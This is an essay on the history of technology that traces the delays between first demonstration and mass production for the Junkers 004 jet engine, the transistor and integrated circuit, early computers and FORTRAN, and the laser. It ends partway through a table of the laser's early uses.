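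Budrass rejects much of Giffard's case. When officials chose the 004 for mass production in May 1943, the head of engine development called it "technically more mature than any aero-engine." They also converted two plants from aviation gasoline to diesel fuel for it, and accepted a drop in output while Junkers retooled. Budrass thinks they made these decisions because they wanted a faster aircraft. He agrees that German metallurgists failed to match Nimonic, but argues that an engine life of 25 hours was enough. A 1942 investigation had found that a Focke-Wulf 190 fighter on the western front lasted 25 hours on average before it was lost or damaged beyond repair, and a Messerschmitt 109 in the east lasted 65. Giffard replies that accepting such a short-lived engine meant sacrificing quality.

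The shortage explains why Junkers used inferior alloys, and so much of the engine's short life, but not why Germany built almost nine times as many jet engines as Britain. Germany could build so many because the engines required little labor and because, as Budrass describes, Junkers lost contracts when Germany cut back bomber production in 1944 and moved most of its workers to the 004. Giffard's argument fits these later decisions better than the engine's origins, since Junkers built the first version without limits on materials. Benson (2019), reviewing *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, grants that the number of German jets was impressive, but describes them as only marginally safe and not enough to affect the war.

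### Longer lives and the first jet airliners

The 004's 25 hours between overhauls was workable for a fighter that would be lost within weeks, but not for an airliner. Flying 3,000 hours a year, an airliner would have needed 120 overhauls per engine each year at that interval, and 20 at the Welland's.

After 1945 metallurgists made stronger nickel alloys. From the 1950s, melting the alloys in a vacuum helped by keeping out air, which would have reacted with the added titanium and aluminum. Designers also returned to cooling the blades. They cast passages inside them and later drilled small holes that spread a film of cooler air over the surface.

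They also changed the structure of the metal. An ordinary casting consists of many small crystals and tends to crack along the boundaries between them when under load at high temperature. In the 1960s the American engine maker Pratt & Whitney learned to cool a casting from one end, so that the boundaries ran along the blade instead of across it. The company then eliminated the boundaries by growing each blade as a single crystal. These blades entered airline service in 1982.

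The gas entering the turbine in modern engines can exceed 1,500°C, which is above the melting point of the blades. At the pressure and 80 percent efficiency used in the earlier table, raising the gas temperature from 800°C to 1,500°C would increase the net work from 106 to about 289 kilojoules per kilogram. Engines also last far longer. By the mid-1960s some airline jets ran for several thousand hours between overhauls, and some later engines have run for more than 20,000 hours before being removed from the wing.

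Airlines could use jets before most of these improvements arrived. The British Comet began carrying passengers in 1952, but crashes caused by metal fatigue in its cabin grounded it in 1954. The Boeing 707 entered service in October 1958. It burned a lot of fuel, but kerosene was cheaper than the high-octane gasoline that piston engines needed. The 707 had up to about 1.7 times as many seats as the DC-7C, one of the last large piston airliners, and flew about 1.6 times as fast, so it could provide nearly three times as many seat-miles per hour of flight.

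*Resource reallocation across successive systemic innovations* (Cattani, 2024) treats civil aviation's move to jets as three innovations: the turbojet, the turboprop and the turbofan. The turboprop, which uses a gas turbine to turn a propeller, was already economical on shorter routes in 1953, when the Vickers Viscount entered service. The turbofan moves more air at a lower speed, so it needs less fuel for the same thrust. Big jets began using it in the early 1960s, which reduced their main disadvantage, high fuel consumption.

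## The transistor: from one working device to cheap, reliable millions

Transistor makers had to grow single crystals long before turbine makers did, and from much purer material. A transistor uses a small electric current or voltage to control a larger current, so it can amplify a faint telephone signal or act as a switch in a computer. Vacuum tubes already did both jobs, but they were bulky, used a lot of power and burned out. On December 16, 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain got the first transistor to work at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Manufacturers sold 1.3 million transistors in 1954 and about 850 million in 1966, according to the magazine Invention & Technology, so sales doubled about every 15 months on average.

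### Why the first transistor was hard to copy

Bardeen and Brattain used germanium, a semiconductor. Pure germanium conducts electricity poorly, but traces of other elements make it conduct better. Some add free electrons and make the material n-type. Others create holes, or missing electrons, which move like positive charges and make it p-type. At a junction, where the two types meet, current flows easily in only one direction.

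The first transistor was a slab of n-type germanium with a very thin p-type layer at its surface. A spring pressed two strips of gold foil onto the surface, a few hundredths of a millimeter apart. IEEE Spectrum's *How the First Transistor Worked* explains that one strip, the emitter, fed holes into the thin layer. The other, the collector, had a strong negative voltage that attracted them. The holes gathering under the collector weakened the barrier at the junction, letting a much larger current flow from the slab into the collector. Small changes in the emitter current caused large changes in the collector current.

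This "point-contact" transistor depended on the exact placement of two metal points and on a surface layer that even its inventors did not fully understand. Manufacturers could improve the collector by passing a large current through it, but the results were unpredictable, and they threw out the failures. Bell Labs' *Present Status of Transistor Development* (1952) acknowledged that supposedly identical units had varied considerably, and that many had changed suddenly with time or temperature. Noise, a random hiss added to the signal, also limited what the transistors could do.

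Outsiders had even more trouble. In April 1949 an engineer at Hughes Aircraft set out to copy Bell's transistors with only a two-paragraph description of the process, as the technology museum SMECC recounts in *Duplicating Ma Bell's Cooking*.

### Purer crystals and a better design

Ordinary germanium consisted of many small crystals, and the boundaries between them interfered with the moving charges. Gordon Teal, a chemist at Bell Labs, argued that transistors needed large single crystals. Few colleagues listened, and William Shockley, who led the transistor research, was skeptical. The Computer History Museum's *1951: First Grown-Junction Transistors Fabricated* describes how Teal built crystal-growing equipment with two helpers and little support from management. He dipped a small seed crystal into molten germanium and slowly drew it out, so that the liquid froze as an extension of the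 seed. He based the method on one that a Polish chemist had published in 1917.

The germanium also had to be extremely pure, because stray impurities could swamp the traces that manufacturers added on purpose. In 1950 and 1951 William Pfann, also at Bell Labs, developed zone refining. When germanium freezes, most impurities stay in the remaining liquid. Pfann melted a narrow band of a germanium bar and moved the molten band along the bar, which swept the impurities toward one end. Repeated passes reduced them to as little as 0.1 parts per billion, which the museum compares to a pinch of salt in three freight cars of sugar.

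In January 1948 Shockley proposed a different transistor, a sandwich of three layers, such as n-type, p-type and n-type, in which current would flow through the body of the crystal instead of along its surface. In April 1950 Teal and Morgan Sparks made one by dropping pellets of impurities into the melt while they drew out the crystal. By the time Bell Labs announced this "junction" transistor in July 1951, it outperformed the best point-contact devices.

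Its behavior was predictable, but it wasted germanium, and workers had to attach a fine gold wire to the thin middle layer under a microscope. In 1952 John Saby of General Electric announced a version that was easier to make. Workers placed dots of the metal indium on both sides of a thin germanium slice and heated the slice, so the indium turned the germanium beneath it p-type. They could treat many dots at once and then cut the slice into separate transistors. Ian Ross, a former president of Bell Labs, calls this version the first transistor that manufacturers could readily make in quantity (*The Foundation of the Silicon Age*, 1997).

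### Silicon, diffusion and oxide masks

Germanium transistors leak current when they get hot, which made them unsuitable for many military uses. Silicon leaks far less but is harder to process because it melts at 1,415°C, compared with 937°C for germanium, and reacts with almost any container when molten. Henry Theuerer of Bell Labs avoided using a container by melting a short section of an upright silicon rod, which surface tension held in place. By early 1955 he had reduced impurities to below one part per billion.

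Teal had moved to Texas Instruments, which in 1954 became the first company to sell silicon transistors. They cost $23.95 each, compared with $3.56 for a germanium transistor, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Production of silicon devices did not overtake that of germanium devices until 1966.

A transistor's speed depended mainly on how thin its middle layer was. Saby's method could get it down to about 10 micrometers, enough for signals of nearly 10 million cycles a second. Diffusion could make the layer much thinner. Workers heated a slice in a vapor containing an impurity, whose atoms seeped into the surface to a depth set by the time and temperature. In 1954 Charles Lee of Bell Labs used diffusion to make a germanium transistor with a middle layer one micrometer thick, which worked at up to 500 million cycles a second.

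Diffusion controlled how deep the impurities went, but manufacturers also had to control where they entered. In 1955 Carl Frosch and Link Derick of Bell Labs found that a thin layer of silicon dioxide kept certain impurities out of the silicon underneath. Nobody found a comparable mask for germanium. Workers could coat the oxide with a light-sensitive resin, project a pattern onto it and etch windows in the oxide, so that impurities entered only through the windows. This let them make hundreds of transistors on one slice, or wafer, of silicon.

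In March 1955 Morris Tanenbaum of Bell Labs made a silicon transistor by diffusion and wrote in his notebook that it "should be a cinch to make" (Science News' *What made the last century's great innovations possible?*). Such a transistor took more than three years to reach the open market. Fairchild Semiconductor, which eight former employees of Shockley's company founded in 1957, delivered its first hundred to IBM in July 1958, at $150 each.

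### Leaving the oxide on

Fairchild's early transistors soon began to fail. Their junctions were exposed at the edges, and specks of dust and solder inside the sealed metal cans could short them out. Workers tapped each can with a pencil eraser to shake any specks loose, and discarded the transistor if it failed.

Jean Hoerni, one of Fairchild's founders, had written down a solution in December 1957. Manufacturers usually removed the oxide mask after diffusion because they considered it dirty. Hoerni proposed leaving it in place to protect the junctions. The company did not pursue the idea at first, partly because it required a fourth photomask and Fairchild's homemade camera could handle only three.

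He demonstrated a working "planar" transistor in March 1959. IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution* reports that at first only a few in every hundred worked, a far lower yield than the older design's. Engineers then dealt with problems such as pinholes in the oxide, and Fairchild began selling planar transistors in April 1960. It had taken 15 months to get from the idea to a demonstration, and another 13 to get to a product.

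### How wiring became the limit

Individual transistors were now fairly reliable, but customers wanted equipment with thousands of them. The Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* (about 1965) notes that the B-58 bomber had 12 times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War. In the years after the war, complex airborne equipment had sometimes run for only minutes between failures.

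As in Kremer's model, a hand-wired assembly of 100 parts that are each 99 percent reliable works only about 37 percent of the time. If the assembly also has 250 soldered joints, each 99.9 percent reliable, that figure falls to about 29 percent.

A factory can test parts in advance and repair bad joints, but nobody can repair a missile in flight. For a system of 10,000 parts to have a 90 percent chance of completing a mission, each part can fail no more than about once in 95,000 missions. Better transistors alone could not make a system this reliable, because the joints would still fail.

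Making the parts together in one piece of silicon replaces most of the soldered joints with printed metal. It also makes yield depend heavily on area, because what usually ruins a chip is a flaw somewhere on its surface. If fatal flaws fall at random:

yield = e^(−flaws per unit of area × chip area)

Suppose fatal flaws average one per 10 square millimeters. Of 100-part circuits that each cover 10 square millimeters, 37 percent will work, the same share as for the hand-wired assembly before counting its joints. If engineers shrink the circuit to one square millimeter, 90 percent will work. The real gain is smaller because finer parts are vulnerable to smaller flaws.

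The disadvantage is that one bad part ruins the whole chip. Manufacturers could tolerate this because a wafer held hundreds of chips, and they could find most of the bad ones before paying to package them. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the government's role in the industry, gives typical yields from the 1970s:

| Stage | New product | Mature product |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the wafer | 70% | 80% |
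| Electrical test on the wafer | 20% | 40% |
| Assembly | 85% | 90% |
| Final test | 75% | 90% |
| All four stages | 9% | 26% |

Yield is lowest at the wafer test. Raising the new product's yield there from 20 to 40 percent would double the number of good chips from each wafer.

### Kilby and Noyce

The armed forces had already paid for several other solutions to the wiring problem. The Navy spent about $5 million on automated assembly in the early 1950s, and the Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on small standard modules. The Air Force preferred "molecular electronics," in which a block of material would do a circuit's job without separate recognizable parts. The integrated circuit did not fit any of these programs.

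Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built a working integrated circuit in the late summer of 1958, without government funding. He showed that resistors and capacitors, like transistors, could be made of semiconductor material, so a whole circuit could be made from a single piece. But he connected the parts by hand with fine gold wires. The Navy ordered 64 custom circuits at $1,000 each, which did not arrive until 1962.

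Robert Noyce of Fairchild found a practical way to make the connections. In January 1959 he wrote that if the insulating oxide stayed on the silicon, strips of metal on top of it could connect the parts underneath. It took 20 months to turn this idea into a circuit sturdy enough to sell, and Fairchild introduced it in March 1961. That year Texas Instruments built a demonstration computer in which 587 integrated circuits did the work of 8,500 separate components.

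Noyce's design was still difficult to manufacture. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) recounts that engineers designing the Apollo guidance computer ordered circuits from five companies other than Fairchild in late 1962, and only one delivered on time. In 1963 Fairchild itself could not keep up with demand. A technician, Ed Porter, suggested growing a layer of silicon on the wafer, a technique called epitaxy that others had recently developed for transistors. Yields rose more than 25-fold, so fewer than 4 percent of the circuits must have worked before.

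### The first buyers

Early transistors cost more than tubes, so they sold where low power or small size was worth the extra money. The first American consumer product to use them was a Sonotone hearing aid in 1952. Hearing aids with tubes drained expensive batteries, and the savings on batteries justified the transistors' higher price. AT&T began using point-contact transistors in its long-distance switching equipment the same year. The industry made only about a million germanium transistors in the first five years, according to Invention & Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket*. Texas Instruments then pushed for a mass-market use, and the first all-transistor pocket radio went on sale in 1954.

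The government was a much larger customer. According to Slomovic, it bought 38 percent of American semiconductors by value in 1955 and 48 percent in 1960, while total sales rose from $40 million to $542 million. In the later 1950s the military paid about twice as much per device as private buyers, partly because it demanded higher quality. At that ratio, the government's 48 percent share by value would be about a third of the devices sold.

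For integrated circuits, the government was at first the only customer:

| Year | US shipments, in millions of dollars | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% |

Prices fell quickly. The Apollo engineers paid $43.50 each for their first hundred Fairchild circuits in early 1962, and an average of $20 to $30 for the nearly 200,000 used in the first version of their computer. By November 1965 Fairchild was selling a simple logic circuit for 99 cents (Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry*). The comparison exaggerates the fall somewhat, because Apollo's circuits had to pass much stricter tests.

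Laws writes that Apollo used 60 percent of American integrated circuits in 1963. This could be a share of the number of circuits, if other buyers paid more for each. It cannot be a share of sales by value if those prices are right, because even if all 200,000 circuits had arrived that year, they would have cost at most $6 million of the $16 million total. By 1965 the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user (Computer History Museum's *1962: Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*).

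### What shortened the delay

Bell Labs or the military might have kept the lab's transistor methods secret. Bell's managers feared that officials would classify the transistor, so they told the military about it only a week before the public announcement in June 1948. During the Korean War the armed forces favored secrecy, while the Department of Justice, which was suing AT&T for monopoly, wanted openness. Texas Instruments asked for a license throughout 1951 and was told, "This business is not for you" (Burgess, 2011).

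The company got its license in 1952. That April, Bell Labs held a symposium to teach licensees how to make transistors, and later symposia covered newer methods. Licensees could also see results early. In December 1956, Shockley's company received a copy of Frosch and Derick's paper on oxide masking, nine months before it was published (The Electrochemical Society Interface, 2007). Several people who read it there later founded Fairchild.

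This openness probably saved years. Bell Labs made most of the early advances, but companies that had learned from it developed the first commercial silicon transistors, the planar process and the integrated circuit. Licensing was only part of the reason, because some of the knowledge moved with people such as Teal and Shockley. General Electric also announced its transistor in the year of the first symposium, and had probably started work on it earlier.

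The military helped more as a customer than as a sponsor of research. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study, which found that "substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors" came directly from defense-sponsored projects. The Air Force report gives the service's own managers far more credit, but the Air Force had chosen molecular electronics as its approach, and the circuits that succeeded came from elsewhere.

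The US government helped pay to scale up production. In 1956 the Army's Signal Corps committed $14 million to improving transistor manufacture at 12 companies, covering the engineering while the companies paid for buildings and equipment. The Apollo and Minuteman programs later bought integrated circuits at prices few private customers would pay, which gave manufacturers a reason to increase the share of circuits that worked. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, had decided not to use integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers.

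Private purchases grew from about $6 million in 1964 to almost $200 million in 1968. The circuits were improving so fast that businesses would probably have adopted them eventually without the government's orders. But someone else would have had to pay for the years when most chips failed, and no private customer seemed willing to in the early 1960s.

### What lengthened it

A 1952 study found that vacuum tube problems kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. But factories already made tubes in large numbers, and Ross recalls that in 1947 tubes seemed able to meet every conceivable need. The transistor therefore had to compete with a mature product from the start, except where weight or battery life mattered most.

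High prices, largely a result of the manufacturing problems, also kept sales down. Texas Instruments wanted to sell a transistor for $2.50 but did not manage it until 1963. Low sales gave manufacturers less of the experience they needed to cut costs, and military orders helped break this cycle.

### Is 1947 a fair starting date?

The transistors that factories later made by the hundreds of millions had a different design from the 1947 device. Riordan and Hoddeson (1997), in *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors*, write that the 1947 device had "almost no commercial impact" in its first decade. That is a little harsh, since telephone equipment used it and companies kept making it until 1966, but the junction transistor was far more important. Annual transistor sales passed one million seven years after the 1947 device and three years after the junction transistor was announced in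 1951.

An earlier date would be harder to defend. In 1925 Julius Lilienfeld proposed a solid-state amplifier that used an electric field to control a semiconductor's conductivity. Attempts to build such a device failed for two decades, and in 1946 Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. Most transistors now work on Lilienfeld's principle, but engineers could not use it until they learned to make clean oxide layers on silicon around 1959.

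1947 is a fair date for the first working transistor. The device demonstrated that year proved that a solid could amplify, and Shockley designed the junction transistor within weeks. But 1947 is a misleading starting point for measuring how long manufacturing took, because for more than two years afterwards no one had a working example of the design that manufacturers would later scale up. Ross dates the end of the scientific phase to about 1951 and estimates that the industry then needed roughly eight years to solve the main development problems, which leads to the planar process of 1959.

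## Early computers: memory, reliability and programming

In late 1945, two years before Bardeen and Brattain demonstrated the transistor, a team at the University of Pennsylvania led by John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert finished ENIAC, a room-sized electronic computer with about 18,000 vacuum tubes. The US Army had ordered the machine for calculating artillery tables. ENIAC could do 5,000 additions a second and was roughly a thousand times as fast as earlier machines with moving parts, but nothing else about it was nearly as large an improvement over those machines.

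### Fast arithmetic and slow preparation

While computing, ENIAC could store only 20 ten-digit numbers. It had to punch any others onto cards, which held eight numbers each, at about 100 cards a minute. It could therefore save only about 13 numbers a second, although it could do 5,000 additions in the same time.

Its programmers set up each problem by plugging in cables and turning switches. They usually spent weeks planning a problem and could then spend days setting it up. Suppose a job took 48 hours to set up and one hour to run. Making the arithmetic ten times faster would shorten the job from 49 hours to 48.1.

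In 1948, ENIAC's users modified the machine to read its instructions from banks of switches, so they no longer had to rewire it for each problem. The change made it about six times slower, but they could now set up a problem in hours, which they considered well worth the loss of speed.

### Three kinds of memory

A mercury delay line stores numbers as sound. A crystal at one end of a tube of mercury turns electrical pulses into sound, and a crystal at the other end turns them back. The computer then amplifies the pulses and sends them through again. Sound takes about a millisecond to travel 1.5 meters through mercury. With a tube of that length, the average wait for a number is therefore half a millisecond, in which time ENIAC could do two additions.

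The Williams tube, developed at the University of Manchester, stores digits as spots of electric charge on the face of a cathode-ray tube. An electron beam can go straight to any spot, so the wait is much shorter. But the charges leak away in a fraction of a second, so the computer has to keep rewriting the digits.

A magnetic core is a tiny ring that stores a one or a zero as the direction of its magnetization. The cores sit in a grid, with a wire through each row and column. To change one core, the computer sends half the necessary current along its row and half along its column, so only the core where the two wires cross gets enough to reverse its magnetization. Cores keep their contents without power. The Computer History Museum's *1953: Whirlwind computer debuts core memory* lists four inventors who filed patents on core memory between 1947 and 1951, so several people evidently thought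 memory was a problem worth solving.

In the table, a word is the group of digits that a computer handles as one number or instruction.

| Memory | Machine and capacity | Typical wait, in microseconds | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury delay lines | EDSAC, Cambridge, 1949: 512 words | 500 | EDVAC, which also used them, needed unscheduled repairs, from all causes, for 70 of 152 hours a week in 1952 |
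| Williams tubes | MANIAC, Los Alamos, 1952: 1,024 words | 10 to 30 | Computer errors of all kinds spoiled 5 to 10% of its time |
| MIT's storage tubes | Whirlwind, early 1953: 2,048 words | 25 to 30 | About 2 alarms a day |
| Magnetic cores | Whirlwind, late 1953: 2,048 words | 8 or 9 | 1 alarm in about 700 hours |

The failure figures for EDVAC, MANIAC and Whirlwind come from the January 1954 issue of the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter*. Only the two Whirlwind figures allow a fair comparison of memories.

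### Whirlwind before and after

Whirlwind, a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was originally intended for a Navy flight simulator, which had to respond as events happened and could not stop to repeat a calculation that went wrong. Its first memory, which used tubes similar to Williams's, caused constant trouble. The project's *Biweekly Report* (1953) records 126 brief computer errors over two weeks in late April and early May, and estimates that 83 percent of the assigned hours were usable.

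Jay Forrester's team replaced half of the storage tubes with cores on August 8, 1953, and the other half on September 5, according to MIT's *Project Whirlwind Summary Report No. 35* (1953). An earlier issue of the Navy newsletter confirms that the new memory had the same capacity as the old one, so the change comes close to a controlled experiment. In the five weeks from November 2 there was one alarm, compared with about 70 expected at the old rate of two a day. By early 1954 operators could use 93 percent of the assigned hours, and MIT's *Project Whirlwind Summary Report No. 37* (1954) adds that they could also schedule more hours because the cores needed less maintenance.

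The old memory had probably limited Whirlwind's speed as well. The machine performed 20,000 operations a second, or one every 50 microseconds. A typical operation accesses memory twice, once for the instruction and once for a number. At 25 microseconds per access, the two accesses would take the full 50 microseconds. With core memory, they would take 18.

Core memories soon grew. IBM's first commercial unit, announced in 1954, held 4,096 words. Later in the decade, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built the TX-0 computer partly to test a memory of 65,536 words, 32 times the size of Whirlwind's (Mitchell, in *TX-0, A Transistor Computer with a 256 by 256 Memory*).

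### Thousands of tubes

Reliability was still enough of a problem in December 1953 for the organizers of a major American computer conference to make it part of their official theme (Institute of Radio Engineers' *Proceedings of the Eastern Joint Computer Conference* (1953)). If tubes fail independently and at a steady rate, then:

average time between failures = average tube life ÷ number of tubes

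MIT (1950) reported that 65 percent of its two main types of tube were still in service after 10,000 hours. If tubes fail at a constant rate, their average life is about 23,000 hours, or more than two and a half years of continuous use. Yet a machine with 5,000 such tubes, about as many as Whirlwind had, would lose one every 4.6 hours on average. A machine with 18,000 would lose one every 77 minutes, and would complete a ten-hour calculation without a failure about once in 2,300 attempts. As in Kremer's model, a machine made of many reliable parts can still be very unreliable.

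ENIAC did much better than this, although at first it lost several tubes on most days and was out of order about half the time. Eckert had designed it to run its tubes well below their rated voltage and power, a practice called derating, which makes parts last longer. Most failures happened while the tubes were warming up or cooling down, so leaving the machine on also helped. Eckert later recalled that a tube failed about every two days and that his team could find it within 15 minutes.

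At that rate, finding failed tubes would have taken less than an hour a week. But according to the Navy newsletter, about 36 of ENIAC's 139 hours a week in 1952 went to unscheduled engineering work. Either Eckert was remembering a good period or most of the trouble had other causes, such as ENIAC's roughly five million soldered joints. EDVAC, its successor, had about a third as many tubes but lost nearly twice as many hours, so the number of tubes was only part of the problem.

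Whirlwind's engineers also used marginal checking. During maintenance they raised or lowered the supply voltages while running test programs. A weak tube would fail during the test, and they could replace it before it spoiled a real calculation. Engineers therefore removed some tubes that had not yet failed in use, so the tube-life figures above somewhat exaggerate how often a machine would break down.

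Transistors have no heater to burn out. Engineers used the TX-0 to test them in fast computer circuits, and in 1959 IBM announced the 1401, a fully transistorized business computer, of which it made more than 10,000.

### From cables to compilers

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so an operator can give it a new job by reading in a tape. The mathematician John von Neumann described such a design in June 1945, before ENIAC had run its first problem. But the design needed a memory large enough for both the program and its data. The lack of one delayed stored-program computers, and EDSAC did not run until May 1949.

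EDSAC's users built up a library of subroutines, which were tested pieces of code for common tasks such as finding a square root. Grace Hopper, who worked on the UNIVAC computer at Remington Rand, then automated part of the work of combining subroutines into programs. Her compilers, the first of which ran in the early 1950s, took subroutines from a library and fitted them together. The word "compiler" now means a program that translates instructions written in a form convenient for people into the computer's own code.

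At least three compilers were in operation by the end of 1953, according to Backus in *Transcript of Presentation*. One, by Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler at MIT, accepted ordinary algebra, but its programs ran about ten times slower than hand-written code because Laning and Zierler had designed it for Whirlwind when the machine had only 1,024 words of memory.

### Why programmers doubted compiled code

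John Backus of IBM proposed a better compiler, FORTRAN, in late 1953. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), he recalls that programmers already cost a computing center at least as much as the computer did, and that they spent a quarter to a half of the computer's time debugging. For a typical problem, planning, writing and correcting the program took more than 90 percent of the elapsed time (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957, *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*), so even an infinitely fast computer would have shortened the job by less than 10 percent.

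Customers were skeptical when Backus's group described its plans, because earlier systems had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten and some of their promoters had made extravagant claims. The new IBM 704 also made efficient code more important. Older machines spent most of their time on slow subroutines for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers, so a little clumsy code elsewhere hardly mattered. The 704 had circuits that did this arithmetic ten times faster, so clumsy code took up a larger share of the running time.

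A rough calculation shows why speed mattered. In *Automatic Programming* (1958), Backus puts programming and debugging at half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem by hand coding. Suppose a compiler cuts programming and debugging costs to a quarter of what they were. The table gives the new total cost, relative to a hand-coding cost of 1.

| Programming's share of the original cost | Compiled program runs as fast | Half as fast | One-fifth as fast |
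|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | 0.63 | 1.13 | 2.63 |
| Three-quarters | 0.44 | 0.69 | 1.44 |

At one-fifth of the speed, the compiler loses money in both cases, so programmers had reasonable doubts about the early systems. Backus's group feared that even half speed would seriously endanger acceptance, and by these figures some customers would have paid more at that speed. A slow system could still be worthwhile for an urgent job that would run only once. Backus's Speedcoding, for the IBM 701, took extra computing time but cut weeks from programming schedules, according to The Computer Museum History Center.

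### What FORTRAN took and what it saved

The group told customers in late 1954 and early 1955 that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and kept giving the same estimate until it finished in April 1957. The work took 18 person-years and produced a program of about 25,000 instructions. Designing the language was fairly easy, and most of the effort went into making the compiled code efficient. For example, the 704 had only three index registers, which programs used to step through lists of numbers. The compiler first wrote code as if the number of registers were unlimited. It then simulated the program to estimate which parts would run most often, and used those estimates to assign the three registers.

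Backus and colleagues give the early example of a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours. He estimated that coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus time to correct it. They concede that a single case chosen by a system's developers is seldom a good measure, and this one does look favorable. Its 47 statements produced about 1,000 machine instructions, or 21 per statement. The average in 1958 was seven, though that figure leaves out subroutines.

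Backus's 1958 paper has better evidence, drawn from the Service Bureau Corporation's records of many jobs. The company, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, found that a working instruction cost about a quarter as much on average with FORTRAN as with hand coding. Users found that FORTRAN programs ran about as fast as hand-coded ones and often took a tenth as long to write. The company did not assign jobs to the two methods at random, so part of the difference may reflect which jobs suited FORTRAN. But customers with their own money at stake adopted FORTRAN quickly, and by the fall of 1958 it was producing more than half of the instructions for the 66 IBM 704s then in use.

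### How the constraint moved

The table gives a date for each change. The last column counts particular models, since these are firmer than estimates of all computers.

| Constraint | What relieved it | Date | Machines at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Vacuum-tube circuits in ENIAC | December 1945 | 1 ENIAC |
| Memory | Magnetic cores in Whirlwind | August 1953 | 18 or 19 IBM 701s; 98 models of computer in a worldwide survey |
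| Programming | FORTRAN | April 1957 | 66 IBM 704s by the fall of 1958 |
| Reliability | Derating, marginal checking and cores, then transistors | Gradually, from 1945 to about 1960 | More than 10,000 IBM 1401s, most of them built after 1960 |

The binding constraint shifted over time, but not in a neat sequence. Memory had caused a large part of Whirlwind's reliability problem, so magnetic cores improved both memory and reliability. FORTRAN arrived while most computers still used vacuum tubes. Relieving one constraint also made it more worthwhile to work on the next, since few people would have written a 25,000-instruction compiler for a machine that could store only 1,024 words and broke down every few hours.

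### Was there a market?

Thomas Watson of IBM almost certainly never said that there was a world market for about five computers, a remark usually cited as evidence that computers spread slowly because few people wanted them. Versions of the quotation differ on the year and on whether the speaker was Watson or his son, and the IEEE Computer Society calls it "probably apocryphal." Freakonomics cites IBM's explanation that it is a garbled version of what Thomas Watson Jr. told stockholders in April 1953. IBM had taken its plans for the 701 computer to some 20 organizations, expecting five orders, and came back with 18.

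A better-documented low estimate comes from Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, who wrote in 1946 that "one machine would suffice to solve all the problems" the whole country demanded of it (Sciencebase's *Predictive text*, 2015). If he was thinking of the calculations that people already did by hand, this was a sensible guess. Rosenberg defends the pessimists in a similar way, arguing that they were roughly right about the market for machines like ENIAC but failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

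By 1952 some customers wanted computers badly. When IBM found that the 701 would cost more to make than planned, it doubled the rent, and customers paid it (History of Computer Communications). But these customers were mostly research laboratories, aircraft companies and government agencies. MIT's engineers wrote in 1953 that Whirlwind was already faster than general scientific work required.

The Army's records for EDVAC suggest that demand sometimes limited how much the computer was used. Between 1952 and 1953, unscheduled repairs fell from 70 hours a week to 55. Productive work rose by only about nine hours, while idle time rose from 2 hours to 26. The records do not show whether the Army lacked problems to solve or finished programs to run. If it lacked programs, the limit would have been programming rather than demand.

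Businesses wanted computers for a different purpose, keeping records. In early 1954 General Electric was preparing to use a UNIVAC for payroll, scheduling and inventory at its appliance factory in Louisville, with expected savings of $500,000 a year. Payroll requires little arithmetic, but the machine has to store thousands of records and finish the job by payday.

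## The laser: waiting for uses and for optical fiber

Theodore Maiman, a physicist at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, built the first laser in May 1960. Computers had an obvious use in payroll, but few people could name a use for the laser, and people soon joked that it was "a solution looking for a problem." Telecommunications, where lasers later had perhaps their largest effect, was an exception. Engineers had that use in mind before anyone had a working laser, and they spent most of the delay developing the other parts they needed.

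### How Maiman's laser worked

An atom that has absorbed energy can release it as light. Light of the right wavelength can trigger the release, and the new light has the same wavelength and direction as the light that triggered it. Albert Einstein predicted this effect, stimulated emission, in 1916. When enough atoms in a material are in the high-energy state, light passing through grows stronger. A laser has a mirror at each end to send the light back and forth, and one mirror lets some of it out as a narrow beam of almost a single wavelength.

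Scientists had the theory and the optical techniques to build a laser in the 1930s, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*, but nobody put them together. The laser grew out of research after the Second World War, when physicists used leftover radar equipment to study molecules with microwaves. Charles Townes of Columbia University and his students built a microwave version of the laser, the maser, in 1954. Four years later he and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs published a design for a version that used light.

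Maiman chose pink ruby, which Schawlow had publicly dismissed because a lamp would have to lift so many of its atoms out of their lowest energy state. According to Hecht's *The Discovery of the Laser*, Maiman calculated that even the brightest continuous lamp would barely be enough, so he used a photographic flashlamp, which is far brighter for an instant. He put a fingertip-sized ruby rod with silvered ends inside the coiled lamp and raised the voltage step by step. Above 950 volts, the ruby's red pulses became much brighter.

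Nelson, Collins and Kaiser, three Bell Labs veterans, point out in *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* (2010) that Maiman had not yet seen a narrow beam, which their own group produced that summer. Accepting their objection would move the starting date by only about three months.

### Testing the joke

GlobalSpec's *For Credible Lasers, See Inside* attributes the joke to Maiman's own assistant, Irnee D'Haenens. Townes, in *The first laser*, recalls hearing it from many people, partly as a challenge. Physicists had a use for the device immediately. Townes told his students to stop trying to build their own laser and do experiments with the ruby one instead. Other uses followed:

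| Date | Use | Scale at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Hughes measures distances by timing reflected pulses | A prototype |
| Late 1961 | Doctors in New York destroy a tumor on a retina | One patient |
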